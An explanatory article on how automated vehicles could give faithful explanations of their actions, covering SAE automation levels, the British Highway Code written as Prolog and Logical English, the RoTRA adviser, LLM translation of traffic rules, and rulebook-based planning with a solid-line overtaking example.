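# How automated vehicles can explain their decisions to other road users and to courts

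## What it means for a vehicle to explain itself, and whom it helps

An automated vehicle does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising. When it brakes, waits or breaks a traffic rule, there is no driver to say why. Researchers in computer science and law have therefore proposed that the software should produce reasons for the vehicle's actions, in a form that pedestrians, police officers, crash investigators and courts can use. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey of this research, defines an explanation broadly as information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome in an intelligible way. It can take the form of text, speech or pictures. Saying that a vehicle "explains itself" is shorthand for its software generating an explanation, which a screen, a phone app or a company's engineer then delivers.

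If a driverless taxi stops at a green light, the driver behind needs to know whether to wait or pull around it. A pedestrian on the kerb may wonder whether it has stopped to let her cross, and a police officer may wonder whether anyone has committed an offence, and if so, who. If a human were driving, all three could look at the driver's face, and the officer could knock on the window and ask. A driverless taxi may not even have a passenger. According to the regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo's robotaxis carry nobody for nearly half the miles they now drive in California.

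Many people now meet these vehicles. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) and operates in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, runs or tests vehicles in 30 cities and covered about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

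Some encounters go worse than the one at the green light. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) includes the account of a California driver who said two Waymo cars cut her off and blocked her for nearly 50 minutes.

### Levels of automation and the driving chain

Whether there is a human to question depends on how much of the driving the system does. The usual scale is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both, and a human remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on.

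The top three levels of automation differ in what the human must do and where the system works. According to *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a Level 3 driver must stay available to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver but works only within limited service areas, and a Level 5 vehicle would need no driver on any road, under any conditions. Under the definition given at the start, only Levels 4 and 5 count as automated vehicles, and today's robotaxis are Level 4. Consumers cannot buy a car at either level, according to NHTSA. In practice, a company therefore runs the vehicle, and questions about it go to that company.

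Two details of the SAE scale matter in a dispute. The level belongs to the feature in use, so a single car can drive at different levels on the same trip. SAE also assigns roles according to the feature's design, regardless of what people actually do, so someone who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control switched on is still the driver. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found a gap between how clear the scale is and what road users, manufacturers and policymakers understand, though they add that a clearly better scale is hard to design.

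The driving system works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense the surroundings. Perception software identifies objects in the sensor data, such as a van, a cyclist or a green traffic light, while localisation software works out where the vehicle is on its map. Prediction software estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering and braking.

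Any of these links could have made the taxi stop at the green light. Low sun may have washed out the camera image, so that the software classified the lamp as red. A localisation error may have placed the taxi one lane over, where a turn arrow really was red. The prediction software may have predicted that the pedestrian would step off the kerb. The planner may have found no room on the far side of the junction and waited to keep the junction clear, or the brakes may have been faulty. The cause can also lie outside the vehicle, because remote staff can step in when a robotaxi runs into trouble. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes."

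From the pavement, a taxi that has stopped to keep a junction clear looks the same as one that has stopped because of a brake fault, but the two call for different responses from the driver behind. That driver should wait in the first case, but may wait for a long time in the second. An explanation that names only the last step ("the planner commanded a stop") is accurate but leaves out why the taxi stopped. Errors in earlier steps also affect later ones, so a planner can apply every rule correctly to a lamp that the perception software has misread.

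### Three burdens on the people around the vehicle

The case for having vehicles explain themselves rests on the claim that unexplained behaviour creates work for other people. This work takes at least three forms, and different people do it.

Other road users, meaning the pedestrians, cyclists, human drivers and emergency crews who meet the taxi but do not ride in it, have perhaps a second or two to predict its behaviour. The reason for the stop matters to them mainly as a clue to what the taxi will do next, so a brief signal from an external display (a light, text or sound on the outside of the vehicle) could help them more than a complete account the following week. They may not always want a reason. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024), a review of the research, cites a study in which people tended to agree that near-crashes and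 emergencies needed an explanation, and agreed less about ordinary driving. A puzzling stop at a green light falls between these cases.

Much of the literature is about trust, which is different from being able to predict the vehicle. Omeiza and colleagues treat explanations as one way to build trust, but they also stress that people's trust should match what the system can do, because too much trust is as bad as too little. A pedestrian who trusts a taxi more after reading a friendly message gains nothing if she still can't predict its next move any better, and she is worse off if the message is wrong.

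After an incident, police officers, crash investigators and, if there is a claim, the injured person and her lawyers have to prove what happened. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, describes an extreme case called the Molly problem, in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a young girl, Molly, as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Omeiza and colleagues argue that an account of what the vehicle observed, and of the road rules and signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause. A milder case would arise in the green-light scene if the driver behind failed to brake in time and ran into the taxi. She would know that the light was green and that the taxi stopped, but the operator would hold the data on what the taxi's software detected and when.

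Who takes the blame or pays depends on the facts and the law. It could be the driver behind, the taxi company, the manufacturer, an insurer, or an injured person whom nobody compensates. In their survey, Omeiza and colleagues distinguish liability from accountability. Liability is legal or financial responsibility. Accountability is an exchange in which one side asks for answers and for things to be put right, and the other answers and, if necessary, accepts responsibility. Automated driving makes that exchange difficult because several parties contribute to perception, planning, control and the management of the system. They warn of "responsibility gaps" as a result.

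A single explanation can't be expected to ease all of these burdens. Predicting what a vehicle will do requires a message within seconds, while proof can wait for weeks but needs detail that an outsider can check. An explanation doesn't shift blame or cost by itself, because the law decides who pays, and a clear account of why the taxi stopped could hurt the case of the driver behind as easily as help it. Explanations can even create work. If companies or courts came to expect pedestrians to read messages on passing cars, a pedestrian who missed one might be found at fault.

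The audiences also differ in what kind of explanation they can use. Omeiza and colleagues sort them into three groups: end users and the wider public; technical staff; and regulators and insurers. A lay person may be content with a sentence that assumes little background, whereas an engineer wants technical detail about the model's inner workings. Both explanations can be correct, as long as the shorter one omits detail without changing the cause it gives for the vehicle's decision.

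### Record, explanation, justification and faithful explanation

Discussions of automated vehicles often treat four things as the same when they can differ. Suppose that in this scene a bin bag lies near the kerb, and the taxi's perception software wrongly classifies it as a person stepping into the road, so the taxi brakes. Four seconds later, by coincidence, an ambulance comes down the side street with its siren on and crosses the junction in front of the stationary taxi.

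A record is stored data on what the vehicle sensed and did, but not why it acted. In this case it might show that the lamp was green throughout, that the software logged a "pedestrian" 18 metres ahead at 14:02:07, that braking began in the same second, and that the microphones picked up a siren at 14:02:11. The entries don't link these events, so a reader has to infer whether one caused another.

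An explanation is a statement of why the vehicle acted as it did, naming the facts and rules that led to the action. "The taxi stopped because an ambulance was approaching and it had to give way" is an explanation. The driver behind would understand it at once and probably accept it, even though it is false.

A justification is an argument that the action was right or lawful, whether or not it reports what caused the action. The taxi company could argue that the stop did no harm and that any vehicle in that position should have been standing still when the ambulance crossed. That may well be a good argument, and the company could make it honestly, even though the ambulance played no part in the decision to brake.

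A faithful explanation names the factors that actually caused the action. In this case, it would be "The taxi stopped because its software mistook a bin bag for a person." Of the four explanations, this one reflects worst on the company, and it is the one an engineer needs, because the software may make the same mistake in front of a lorry when there is no ambulance to justify stopping. The police officer may care more about the justification if she only has to decide whether to issue a ticket, but an injured person who claims that the system was defective needs to know that it mistook the bag for a person.

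The record lets an outsider tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Braking began four seconds before the siren, so the ambulance explanation cannot be right. Omeiza and colleagues say that event recording of the kind the US National Transportation Safety Board has called for could support faithful explanations in crash investigations. Timing will not always settle the matter. If the siren and the bag had come in the same second, investigators would have had to rerun the software on the stored data, once without the bag and once without the siren, to see in which run the taxi drove on.

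Human drivers also give mistaken or self-serving reasons, but an officer can question them on the spot and a court can cross-examine them. With an automated vehicle, the company that supplies the explanation may also have the most to lose from a faithful one.

### The parts of a full explanation

Now change the facts again, and suppose that the ambulance really was the reason. Suppose also that the taxi's software decides by explicit rules, two of which are that a vehicle must not hold up traffic at a green light and that a vehicle must give way to an ambulance with its siren on. (These rules are made up for the example, and real traffic codes word such duties in their own ways.) A full explanation of the stop then has four parts:

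1. The facts perceived: the light is green, and an ambulance with its siren on is approaching from the left, 80 metres away.
2. The rule applied: a vehicle must give way to an ambulance with its siren on.
3. The exception or priority used: the taxi cannot both keep traffic moving and give way, and the rule about holding up traffic is the one that yields.
4. What would have changed the action: with no siren, the taxi would have driven on.

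A critic can challenge each part of the explanation on different grounds. A witness or a video can contradict the stated facts. A lawyer can argue that the rule is not the law, or that an ambulance 80 metres away is not yet close enough for the rule to apply.

The third part covers exceptions and rule priorities, which are easy to confuse. An exception is a condition under which the law permits what a rule otherwise forbids, as when the ban on holding up traffic includes the words "unless the way ahead is blocked". A rule priority determines which rule a vehicle should follow when it cannot obey both. The stop at the green light relies on a priority. Without this part, the police officer would see that the car broke a rule but not that another rule required it to.

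The fourth part is the most likely to answer the question people have. The driver behind the taxi wants to know why it did not go when the light was green. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report a study that compared answers to several kinds of question, including "why", "why not", "what if" and "how", and found that the "why not" answers improved people's understanding the most. Stating what would have changed the action also separates the facts that affected it from those that were merely present. For example, the pedestrian on the kerb does not belong in the explanation if the taxi would have stopped without her.

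This test has a known weakness when either of two facts would have been enough to stop the taxi, such as a siren and a real child in the road. If only one is removed, the taxi still stops, so the test seems to show that neither mattered, although an honest explanation has to name both.

All four parts are fairly easy to produce when software decides by following written rules. This makes it attractive to write the British Highway Code as a logic program, as researchers in Swansea and Bologna have proposed. Many driving systems instead rely on neural networks, which learn from examples and contain no list of rules to quote. A person or another program then has to reconstruct the reasons, and a fluent reconstruction can be as wrong as the story about the ambulance.

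## The British Highway Code written as a logic program

The Highway Code is the UK Department for Transport's official guide to using British roads, written for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. The computer can also produce a trace, a list of the steps it took to reach a conclusion. Researchers have written legislation as logic programs since at least 1986, when a team encoded the British Nationality Act.

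In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) propose writing the Highway Code as a logic program that an automated vehicle can consult while driving. They expect that the vehicle's explanations would leave people who meet it with less to work out for themselves, and would help officials decide whether a breach of the rules deserves a penalty.

### One code for human and machine drivers

Sartor and colleagues defend using the Highway Code, rather than rules written specially for machines, on grounds of fairness. Without a human driver, liability falls mostly on manufacturers and programmers. The law tests careless drivers and defective products differently, but Sartor and colleagues argue that people expect the same thing in both cases: a machine that replaces a driver should be at least as safe as the driver. They conclude that the vehicle should bear the same duty of care as a human,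 and that one code of conduct should govern both. It follows, in their view, that people should be able to question the vehicle as they would a human driver.

A police officer who stops a driver for going through a red light can ask what she saw and why she went on, then compare her answers with the published rules. If an automated vehicle follows the same rules, the officer can check its trace in the same way. But if it follows private rules, the company can reply that the vehicle complied with a rule the officer has never seen.

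A shared code might also help people who never ask for an explanation, because they could expect the same behaviour from every car. Several experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said that obeying traffic law sets a clear standard of behaviour when the right action is uncertain. One wanted vehicles to log incidents such as red-light violations, to support public accountability. The British government is consulting on ten principles, one of which is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

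The Code is difficult to write as a logic program because it was written for people. Its wording distinguishes two kinds of rule. Rules with the words MUST or MUST NOT restate the law, and a driver who breaks one commits a criminal offence. Rules with softer wording, such as "should" or a plain "do", are advice. Ignoring advice does not in itself lead to prosecution, but a court can use it as evidence when deciding who is liable for a crash.

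Both kinds can occur in a single rule. Under rule 171, a driver who reaches a junction with a Stop sign and a solid white line MUST stop before crossing that line. The rule also tells drivers to wait for a safe gap before moving off, but does not use MUST. A human reader can interpret "safe gap", but a program needs a test for it. Some advice has no obvious meaning for a machine. Rule 170 tells drivers to watch out for cyclists and pedestrians, who are not always easy to see. Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, ask what this advice adds for a vehicle that already checks all its surroundings constantly.

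### From English to Prolog

Sartor and colleagues began with rules 170 to 183, which deal with junctions. They wrote each rule in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run as a program. Its sentences must fit templates with slots. One template in an example by Dal Pont and colleagues is "*a person* is a parent of *a person*", where the asterisks mark the slots. Within a rule, "a vehicle" introduces an unspecified vehicle and "the vehicle" refers back to it. A sentence such as "a vehicle can enter the junction if the vehicle has green light" is therefore readable and executable.

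Software then translates the Logical English into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Prolog answers a query by looking for facts and rules that prove it. The two permissions in *Mind the Gaps*, shortened here and put into Prolog, look like this:

```
can_enter(V) :- ambulance(V),   \+ must_give_way(V).
can_enter(V) :- green_light(V), \+ must_give_way(V).
```

In this code, `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and `\+` means "it cannot be proved that". Under these rules, a vehicle may enter the junction if it is an ambulance or has a green light, but in either case only if the program cannot prove that it must give way to another vehicle. Sartor and colleagues present the code as a model of rule 171, although that rule is about Stop signs and the code is about traffic lights.

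The last part of the system is a traffic simulation in NetLogo, a tool for modelling many independent agents at once. It has three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with Stop signs. Cars and ambulances appear at the edges and turn at random. Some cars represent human drivers, who react with a delay and occasionally speed. NetLogo enforces only physical limits, such as preventing two vehicles from occupying the same space. With Prolog switched off, the vehicles still drive and avoid each other, but they no longer follow traffic law.

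### A car and an ambulance at a red light

The main example in *Mind the Gaps* has two vehicles, a car numbered 173 and an ambulance numbered 253. Each faces a red light and has the goal of entering the junction.

Before moving, each vehicle queries the rules. Car 173 is not an ambulance and has no green light, so both rules fail and it has no permission to enter. The ambulance rule succeeds for vehicle 253 because nothing in the facts shows that it must give way.

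Now suppose both vehicles enter anyway. A monitor, which represents a traffic camera or a police officer, watches one stretch of road. It detects only what is visible from outside, such as the colour of the light and a vehicle's position and speed, and it does no legal reasoning. It records a potential violation if the light is red and a vehicle is not stopped, so it records one for the car and one for the ambulance.

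Each potential violation goes to a validator, the program's counterpart of the official who decides about a penalty. The validator runs the same permission rules as the vehicle and sorts the result into one of two categories:

```
potential_violation(V) :- red_light(V), \+ stopped(V).
punishable(V) :- potential_violation(V), \+ can_enter(V).
mitigated(V)  :- potential_violation(V), can_enter(V).
```

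The car had no permission, so its violation is punishable. Sartor and colleagues give the penalty for failing to comply with a traffic sign as £100 and three points on the licence. The ambulance had permission, so its violation is "mitigated" and carries no penalty.

This division of labour resembles what happens with human drivers, where a camera records the car and someone else considers the driver's explanation. But the rules are cruder than the law they represent. They exempt an ambulance even when it is not answering an emergency call, so a crew returning to the station with an empty vehicle could pass every red light. The monitor's rule also omits the stop line. A car slowing down for a red light would count as a violator because it is moving while the light is red, unless the monitor checks only the area beyond the line.

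### What the trace contains

After a query, Logical English can turn the trace back into plain language. For the ambulance, it would read roughly "253 can enter the junction because 253 is an ambulance, and it is not the case that 253 must give way to another vehicle." An officer can follow that without knowing Prolog, and more easily than a table of sensor readings.

The sentence does not mention the red light, though, because the ambulance rule never tests the light's colour, so the colour never enters the proof. An officer who wants to know why the ambulance passed a red light learns that it had permission, but has to work out for herself that this permission overrides the usual duty to stop. To show the exception, the program would need a different rule, such as a duty to stop at red for every vehicle except an ambulance on call.

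Refusals are harder to explain than permissions because when car 173 stays put, there is no successful proof to print. A useful explanation has to go through every rule that might have allowed the car to go and name the condition that failed in each. This is easy with two rules, but the full Code contains 307.

The trace gives the reason the program allowed an action, which may not be the reason the vehicle took it. The later paper *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025) assumes that machine-learning software does the driving and that the logic program checks the actions this software proposes. If such a vehicle pulls out of a side road too slowly, the trace may show that pulling out was lawful, but the learned software caused the slowness. By the definitions used here, the trace is a justification, and it is a faithful explanation only when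 the logic program's answer decided what the vehicle did, as when it blocks a move.

Both papers also assume that the sensor readings are correct. This separates the legal problem from perception, which is reasonable for a first model, but it leaves out a kind of error that matters a great deal after a crash. Suppose car 173's camera software reads a red light as green. The green-light rule succeeds, the car drives on, and the monitor correctly records a potential violation. In the worked example, however, the validator uses the same scenario as the vehicle, in which the light is green. The car "can" enter, so the validator marks the violation as mitigated. The result is a valid trace that presents a serious perception fault as a lawful act. To avoid this, the validator would need to take the colour of the light from the monitor or another source outside the car.

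Missing sensor readings also cause errors, because Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false. If the sensors miss a cyclist who has priority, the program cannot prove that the vehicle must give way, so it permits the vehicle to proceed.

*Mind the Gaps* reports no study with the people whose burden the system is supposed to reduce. Its simulated pedestrians cross when they reach a road, check only for a car immediately approaching, and receive no explanation. The trace could plausibly save a police officer or an investigator some work. A pedestrian would benefit only indirectly, if obeying the Code makes the vehicle easier to predict.

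### Exceptions and excuses

Even with perfect sensors, the validator would have another problem. Sartor and colleagues mention a driver who is caught speeding but receives no penalty because she explains that she was dealing with a medical emergency. Their rules cannot produce this result. They treat her speeding as a potential violation, which becomes punishable because no rule permits her to exceed the limit.

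The driver has an excuse, which means she broke the law but whoever judges the case decides not to punish her, or to punish her less. The ambulance has an exception, which makes its action lawful. The scheme in *Mind the Gaps* counts a violation as mitigated only when the rules permit the action, so all its mitigated violations are exceptions.

One could add a permission to speed in a medical emergency. The validator would then let the driver off, but the program would be stating that speeding in an emergency is lawful, and any vehicle that consulted it could plan to speed. It would be more accurate to add a category:

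```
excused(V) :- potential_violation(V), \+ permitted(V), accepted_excuse(V).
```

The rule for punishable violations would also need a condition that there is no accepted excuse. This condition is easy to write, but deciding who supplies the fact `accepted_excuse` is hard. The vehicle cannot supply it, because it would then be determining whether its own violation was excused.

The distinction applies differently to an automated vehicle. A woman driving a sick child to hospital decides under pressure, in a situation she did not plan for, which is part of why people are inclined to forgive her. Sartor and colleagues point out that an automated vehicle's general behaviour has to be settled when its makers build it. If a robotaxi speeds because a passenger has collapsed, somebody at the company decided months earlier that it would. That looks more like a company writing its own exception to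 the speed limit than like an excuse, and there is a good case for leaving such exceptions to legislators. The counterargument is that nobody can list every emergency in advance.

Sartor and Wyner separate explicit exceptions, such as those for emergency vehicles, from reasons an ordinary vehicle might have for breaking a rule. They call such a reason the vehicle's "justification". Unlike the sense defined earlier, this means the vehicle's overall goal, such as rushing a patient to hospital. After an incident, the camera sends their validator the detected violation, and the vehicle sends its type, status, view of its surroundings and trace. The validator can then take into account circumstances that no rule lists, such as the need to let an ambulance pass.

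The code, however, again merges the two ideas by treating a justification as an exception. A vehicle must stop at a Stop sign unless it has an exception. Being an emergency vehicle is one exception, and having a justification of any kind is another. Sartor and Wyner discuss being in a hurry as one of a vehicle's goals, so under this rule a vehicle that asserts it is in a hurry does not have to stop. They describe this part as a proof of concept, and the code for judging violations was still in progress when they published.

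In the same paper, each vehicle has a stock of penalty tokens, modelled on licence points, and may break a MUST rule if it has enough tokens to cover the penalty. Each vehicle also has a risk level, where a higher number means more willingness to break rules. If a vehicle with 12 tokens and a risk level of 0.8 commits a breach with a 3-token penalty, the program deducts the tokens and lowers the risk level by the same proportion, a quarter, leaving it with 9 tokens and a risk level of 0.6. The penalties are meant to make vehicles more careful. But the scheme also lets a vehicle exchange tokens for permission to breach a legal duty. A faithful explanation of a missed Stop sign would therefore have to include the fact that the vehicle had enough tokens, which a police officer would be unlikely to accept from a human driver.

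In their newest paper, *Using LLMs to Develop Legal Rule Ontologies for Compliance Checking* (2026), Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner sort behaviour into classes instead of deriving it from Prolog rules. Each situation has a class of compliant vehicles and a class of violating ones, and no vehicle can belong to both. Their instructions make "mitigated" a subclass of "compliant". A mitigated breach is therefore by definition still not a breach, and the scheme still has no class that fits the speeding driver with the sick child.

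### RoTRA, an adviser that outsiders can query

A group at the University of Manchester had already covered far more of the Code. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes their system, RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor). They went through all 307 rules of the Code by hand and produced 313 Prolog rules. They left out Code rules that make no sense for an automated car, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into several parts.

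A car sends RoTRA three things: a context (standard driving or an emergency), a set of beliefs about the road, and a set of intentions. A rule *r* applies in a situation *s* when

beliefs(*r*) ⊆ beliefs(*s*), intentions(*r*) ⊆ intentions(*s*), and context(*r*) = context(*s*).

A rule applies if the car has reported everything the rule requires and the contexts match. RoTRA collects the actions from all the rules that apply and labels each one "must" or "should". For example, if a car has left a patch of fog with its fog lights on, it reports that visibility is clear. RoTRA returns an instruction that the car must turn the fog lights off, along with three general duties: to be considerate, to drive with care and attention, and not to drive dangerously. A query about a red light took about a thousandth of a second on an ordinary desktop computer.

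RoTRA only advises, and the car's own software decides. Collenette and colleagues rightly want a car to be free to do more than the rules demand. Rule 113, for example, allows headlights to be off at night on a street with lighting, but a car without headlights would alarm other road users. The drawback is that RoTRA does not check whether its recommendations conflict. The group also noticed an unwritten ranking in the Code, in which a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent ones, but left such rankings out of the program.

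To test the idea, Collenette and colleagues put simulated cars through three tasks in a simple grid world. A "reactive" car followed every recommendation. A "morally bankrupt" car followed only those marked "must" and otherwise tried to finish as quickly as possible. Both obeyed the traffic lights. The morally bankrupt car stayed in the overtaking lane after overtaking, and it cut in front of oncoming traffic when turning right. Collenette and colleagues would have failed it on a driving test, even though it was driving legally. This supports the one-code argument, because it shows how much of what people expect from a driver is in the advisory rules. A company that programmed only the MUST rules would have a car whose manoeuvres were all legally defensible but which was still dangerous at junctions.

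Collenette and colleagues also claim that a regulator could check whether a car obeys the rules without seeing its source code, which companies rarely want to share and which may be unreadable if it consists of neural networks. The regulator would need only what the car reported to RoTRA, what RoTRA recommended, and what the car then did. If the car broke a rule, these records would also show whether it had wrong information about the road or disregarded correct advice. In the case of the bin bag that the software mistook for a person, they would show that the car had reported a person to RoTRA.

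The check works only if the car reports its beliefs truthfully. Collenette and colleagues state this assumption and cite Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently in emissions tests than in ordinary use. They concede that RoTRA moves the problem of trust from the car to the tool and the certification process. In a simulated driving test, the examiners know whether the light was red because they built the scene. On a real street they would need camera footage or a witness, as the validator in *Mind the Gaps* does.

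Because the contexts have to match exactly, a car that reports an emergency receives none of the rules filed under standard driving. This fits the group's reading of the Code, in which most rules do not apply in an emergency. But RoTRA does not test whether the emergency is real, so a car could also use a false report as an excuse to avoid nearly all of its legal advice.

RoTRA has so far run only on very simple junction examples in the grid world, according to a project description from the University of Manchester (2026). The proposed project would build a car that follows RoTRA's recommendations unless it detects an ethically imperative reason to disobey.

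### Language models as translators

Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, and programmers have to revise them when the Code changes. The newer studies therefore use large language models to translate the Code. Dal Pont and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B translate junction rules into Logical English step by step. Software checked the grammar of the result and returned any errors to the model for correction.

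Three reviewers with experience in logic programming then judged the translations of four rules. By majority vote, they found three translations faithful to the source text, but only one was correct Logical English after the grammar check. In the two cases that needed a correction, the model identified one of the errors and fixed neither. Dal Pont and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and four rules are too few to support firm conclusions.

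The reviewers rated the model's translation of Rule 175 faithful but not correct. The rule requires drivers to stop at the line unless the light is green. On amber, they may go on only if they have already crossed the line or are so close to it that stopping might cause a collision. The model produced one rule saying that the vehicle must stop if the light is not green, and another saying that it can go on at amber in those two cases. Since amber is not green, both rules apply to a car right at the line when the light is amber. Nothing marks the amber rule as an exception to the duty to stop, so the program concludes both that the car must stop and that it can go on.

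The class-based version of rule 171 by Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner has the subtler fault of treating advice as law. It counts a vehicle as violating the rule if the vehicle fails to stop behind the line or fails to wait for a safe gap, but by the Code's own convention only the stop is a legal requirement. The three present this output as correct. Their automatic checks deal mainly with syntax and structure, and they say that a deeper check of meaning, including expert review, is still needed.

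In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, a separate group in Tokyo (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately GPT-4.1 could translate twenty rules, drawn from German court decisions about the solid white line, into code. The model translated 15 of the 20 correctly when instructed to describe the traffic scene before writing any code, 12 when given ordinary English with worked examples, and 11 when given text in the style of Logical English. The last result counts slightly against the idea that controlled English makes translation easier, although the input only imitated Logical English and the difference from ordinary English was a single rule. Even with the best method, the model mistranslated one rule in four. A vehicle running on a faulty translation would still produce a complete and readable trace, but the trace would rest on a rule that the law does not contain.

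## Crossing a solid line to pass a stopped vehicle

Suppose a van has broken down on a British road with double white lines down the middle, and the line on the van's side is solid. An automated vehicle behind the van cannot pass without putting its right-hand wheels over the line. A traffic camera would record a potential violation, as would the monitor in the Highway Code program. Yet a human driver could lawfully pass the van, and most would. An explanation has to show why the crossing was lawful and also why the vehicle crossed instead of waiting, because the law permits the crossing but does not require it.

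### What the law allows

Under Rule 129 of the Highway Code, in the chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers MUST NOT cross or straddle a solid line on their side unless it is safe and they need to enter a side road or adjoining premises. If necessary, and provided the road is clear, they may also cross it to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less.

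Rule 129 summarises law set out in the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016. The part headed *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9* lists eight exceptions. Rule 129 omits three of them, which allow a driver to cross the line to avoid an accident, because of circumstances outside the driver's control, or to obey a police officer, traffic officer or traffic warden. All eight exceptions apply only if the crossing is safe and necessary.

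A car programmed from the Code alone would therefore have no exception for swerving around a child. It might also wait too long, because the Code requires the road to be "clear", while the regulations require the crossing to be safe. If another car is approaching from 400 metres away, the road is arguably not clear, but there may be plenty of time to pass the van.

Neither text specifies why or for how long the vehicle ahead must be stationary. A lorry waiting at a red light is also stationary, so only the word "necessary" prevents a driver from overtaking the whole queue. It is less clear whether passing the van is "necessary" if its driver is already walking back with her keys.

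### Writing the exception into the rule

*Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Manas and Paschke, 2023) expresses traffic rules in metric temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. It joins each exception to a base rule with the word "or". In its worked example, from German law, a car at a red light must stop before the stop line, or it may cross the line if an emergency vehicle is behind it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of the field, illustrates the same method with a solid line and a stalled vehicle.

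Applied to the British rule, and simplified, the method gives:

```
G( solid_line  ⇒  keeps_left  ∨
     ( safe ∧ necessary ∧ ( stationary_vehicle_ahead ∨ slow_cycle_ahead ∨ ... ) ) )
```

Here `G` means "at every moment", `⇒` means "if … then", `∨` means "or" and `∧` means "and". The dots stand for the other exceptions.

If the car crosses the line to pass the van and all the conditions hold, the formula is true and the software reports that the car complied. That result does not show whether the car kept left or used an exception. Manas and Paschke's software also records, once a second, whether each component of the formula is true. For the van, this record would show that `keeps_left` became false while `safe`, `necessary` and `stationary_vehicle_ahead` were true, which is enough to identify the exception.

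Adding an exception with "or" permits crossing but never requires it. Manas and Paschke altered one of their test scenes so that the car stayed behind the stop line and the emergency vehicle ran into it. They count this as a failure by the car, but under their printed formula a car that stops at the line has complied, whatever is behind it. This is a flaw in a rule about giving way to ambulances, but it is the right reading of the law for passing the van, because rule 129 contains the word "may". A car that stays behind the van doesn't break the rule however long it waits, so another part of the software has to supply the reason for crossing.

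### Rulebooks

It can come, for example, from a rulebook, which is a finite set of rules with an order of priority among them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed rulebooks at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

Each rule is a function *r* that gives every possible trajectory *x* a score *r*(*x*) of zero or more. (A trajectory here includes the movements of everyone in the scene.) Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. The priorities then determine which trajectories are better. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if:

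for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-priority rule *r′* with *r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*).

In other words, *x* may do worse than *y* on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. If every rule has its own rank, the planner compares trajectories on the top rule and moves down a rank only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order.

Censi and colleagues score rule violations because they expect a car will sometimes have to break a rule, and they want it to do so as little as possible. Their example is a 45 km/h speed limit. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment gets the same score however long it keeps speeding. If the score is the time spent above the limit, the best trajectory returns to a legal speed quickly.

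### A worked example with three trajectories

An automated car comes up behind a stopped van, and nothing is coming the other way. The numbers in this example are invented. The lane is 4.2 metres wide, and the van takes up the 2.1 metres nearest the kerb. The car is 1.9 metres wide, so if it stays in its lane it can leave a gap of at most 20 centimetres. Its clearance rule requires 1 metre, which would put 80 centimetres of the car over the solid line.

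| Trajectory | Collision (impact speed, m/s) | Clearance (metres short of 1 m) | Line (seconds over it) | Progress (seconds lost in the next 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

All three trajectories tie on collision, so the choice depends on how the designer ranks the other rules:

| Priority, highest first | Choice |
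|---|---|
| Collision, clearance, line, progress | Wait |
| Collision, clearance, progress, line | Cross the line |
| Collision, line, progress, clearance | Squeeze past |

If the planner ranks clearance first, the solid-line rule second and progress third, the car waits for as long as the van stays there. The clearance rule eliminates squeezing past the van and the line rule eliminates crossing, so the planner never compares delays. Even a six-hour delay would not outweigh four seconds over the line, because a strict order allows no trade-offs between ranks.

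"I crossed to make progress" is therefore an incomplete explanation. The car had the goal of making progress under all three orders, but it crossed only because its designer had ranked progress above obeying the solid line. A complete explanation would include the designer's choice of ranking.

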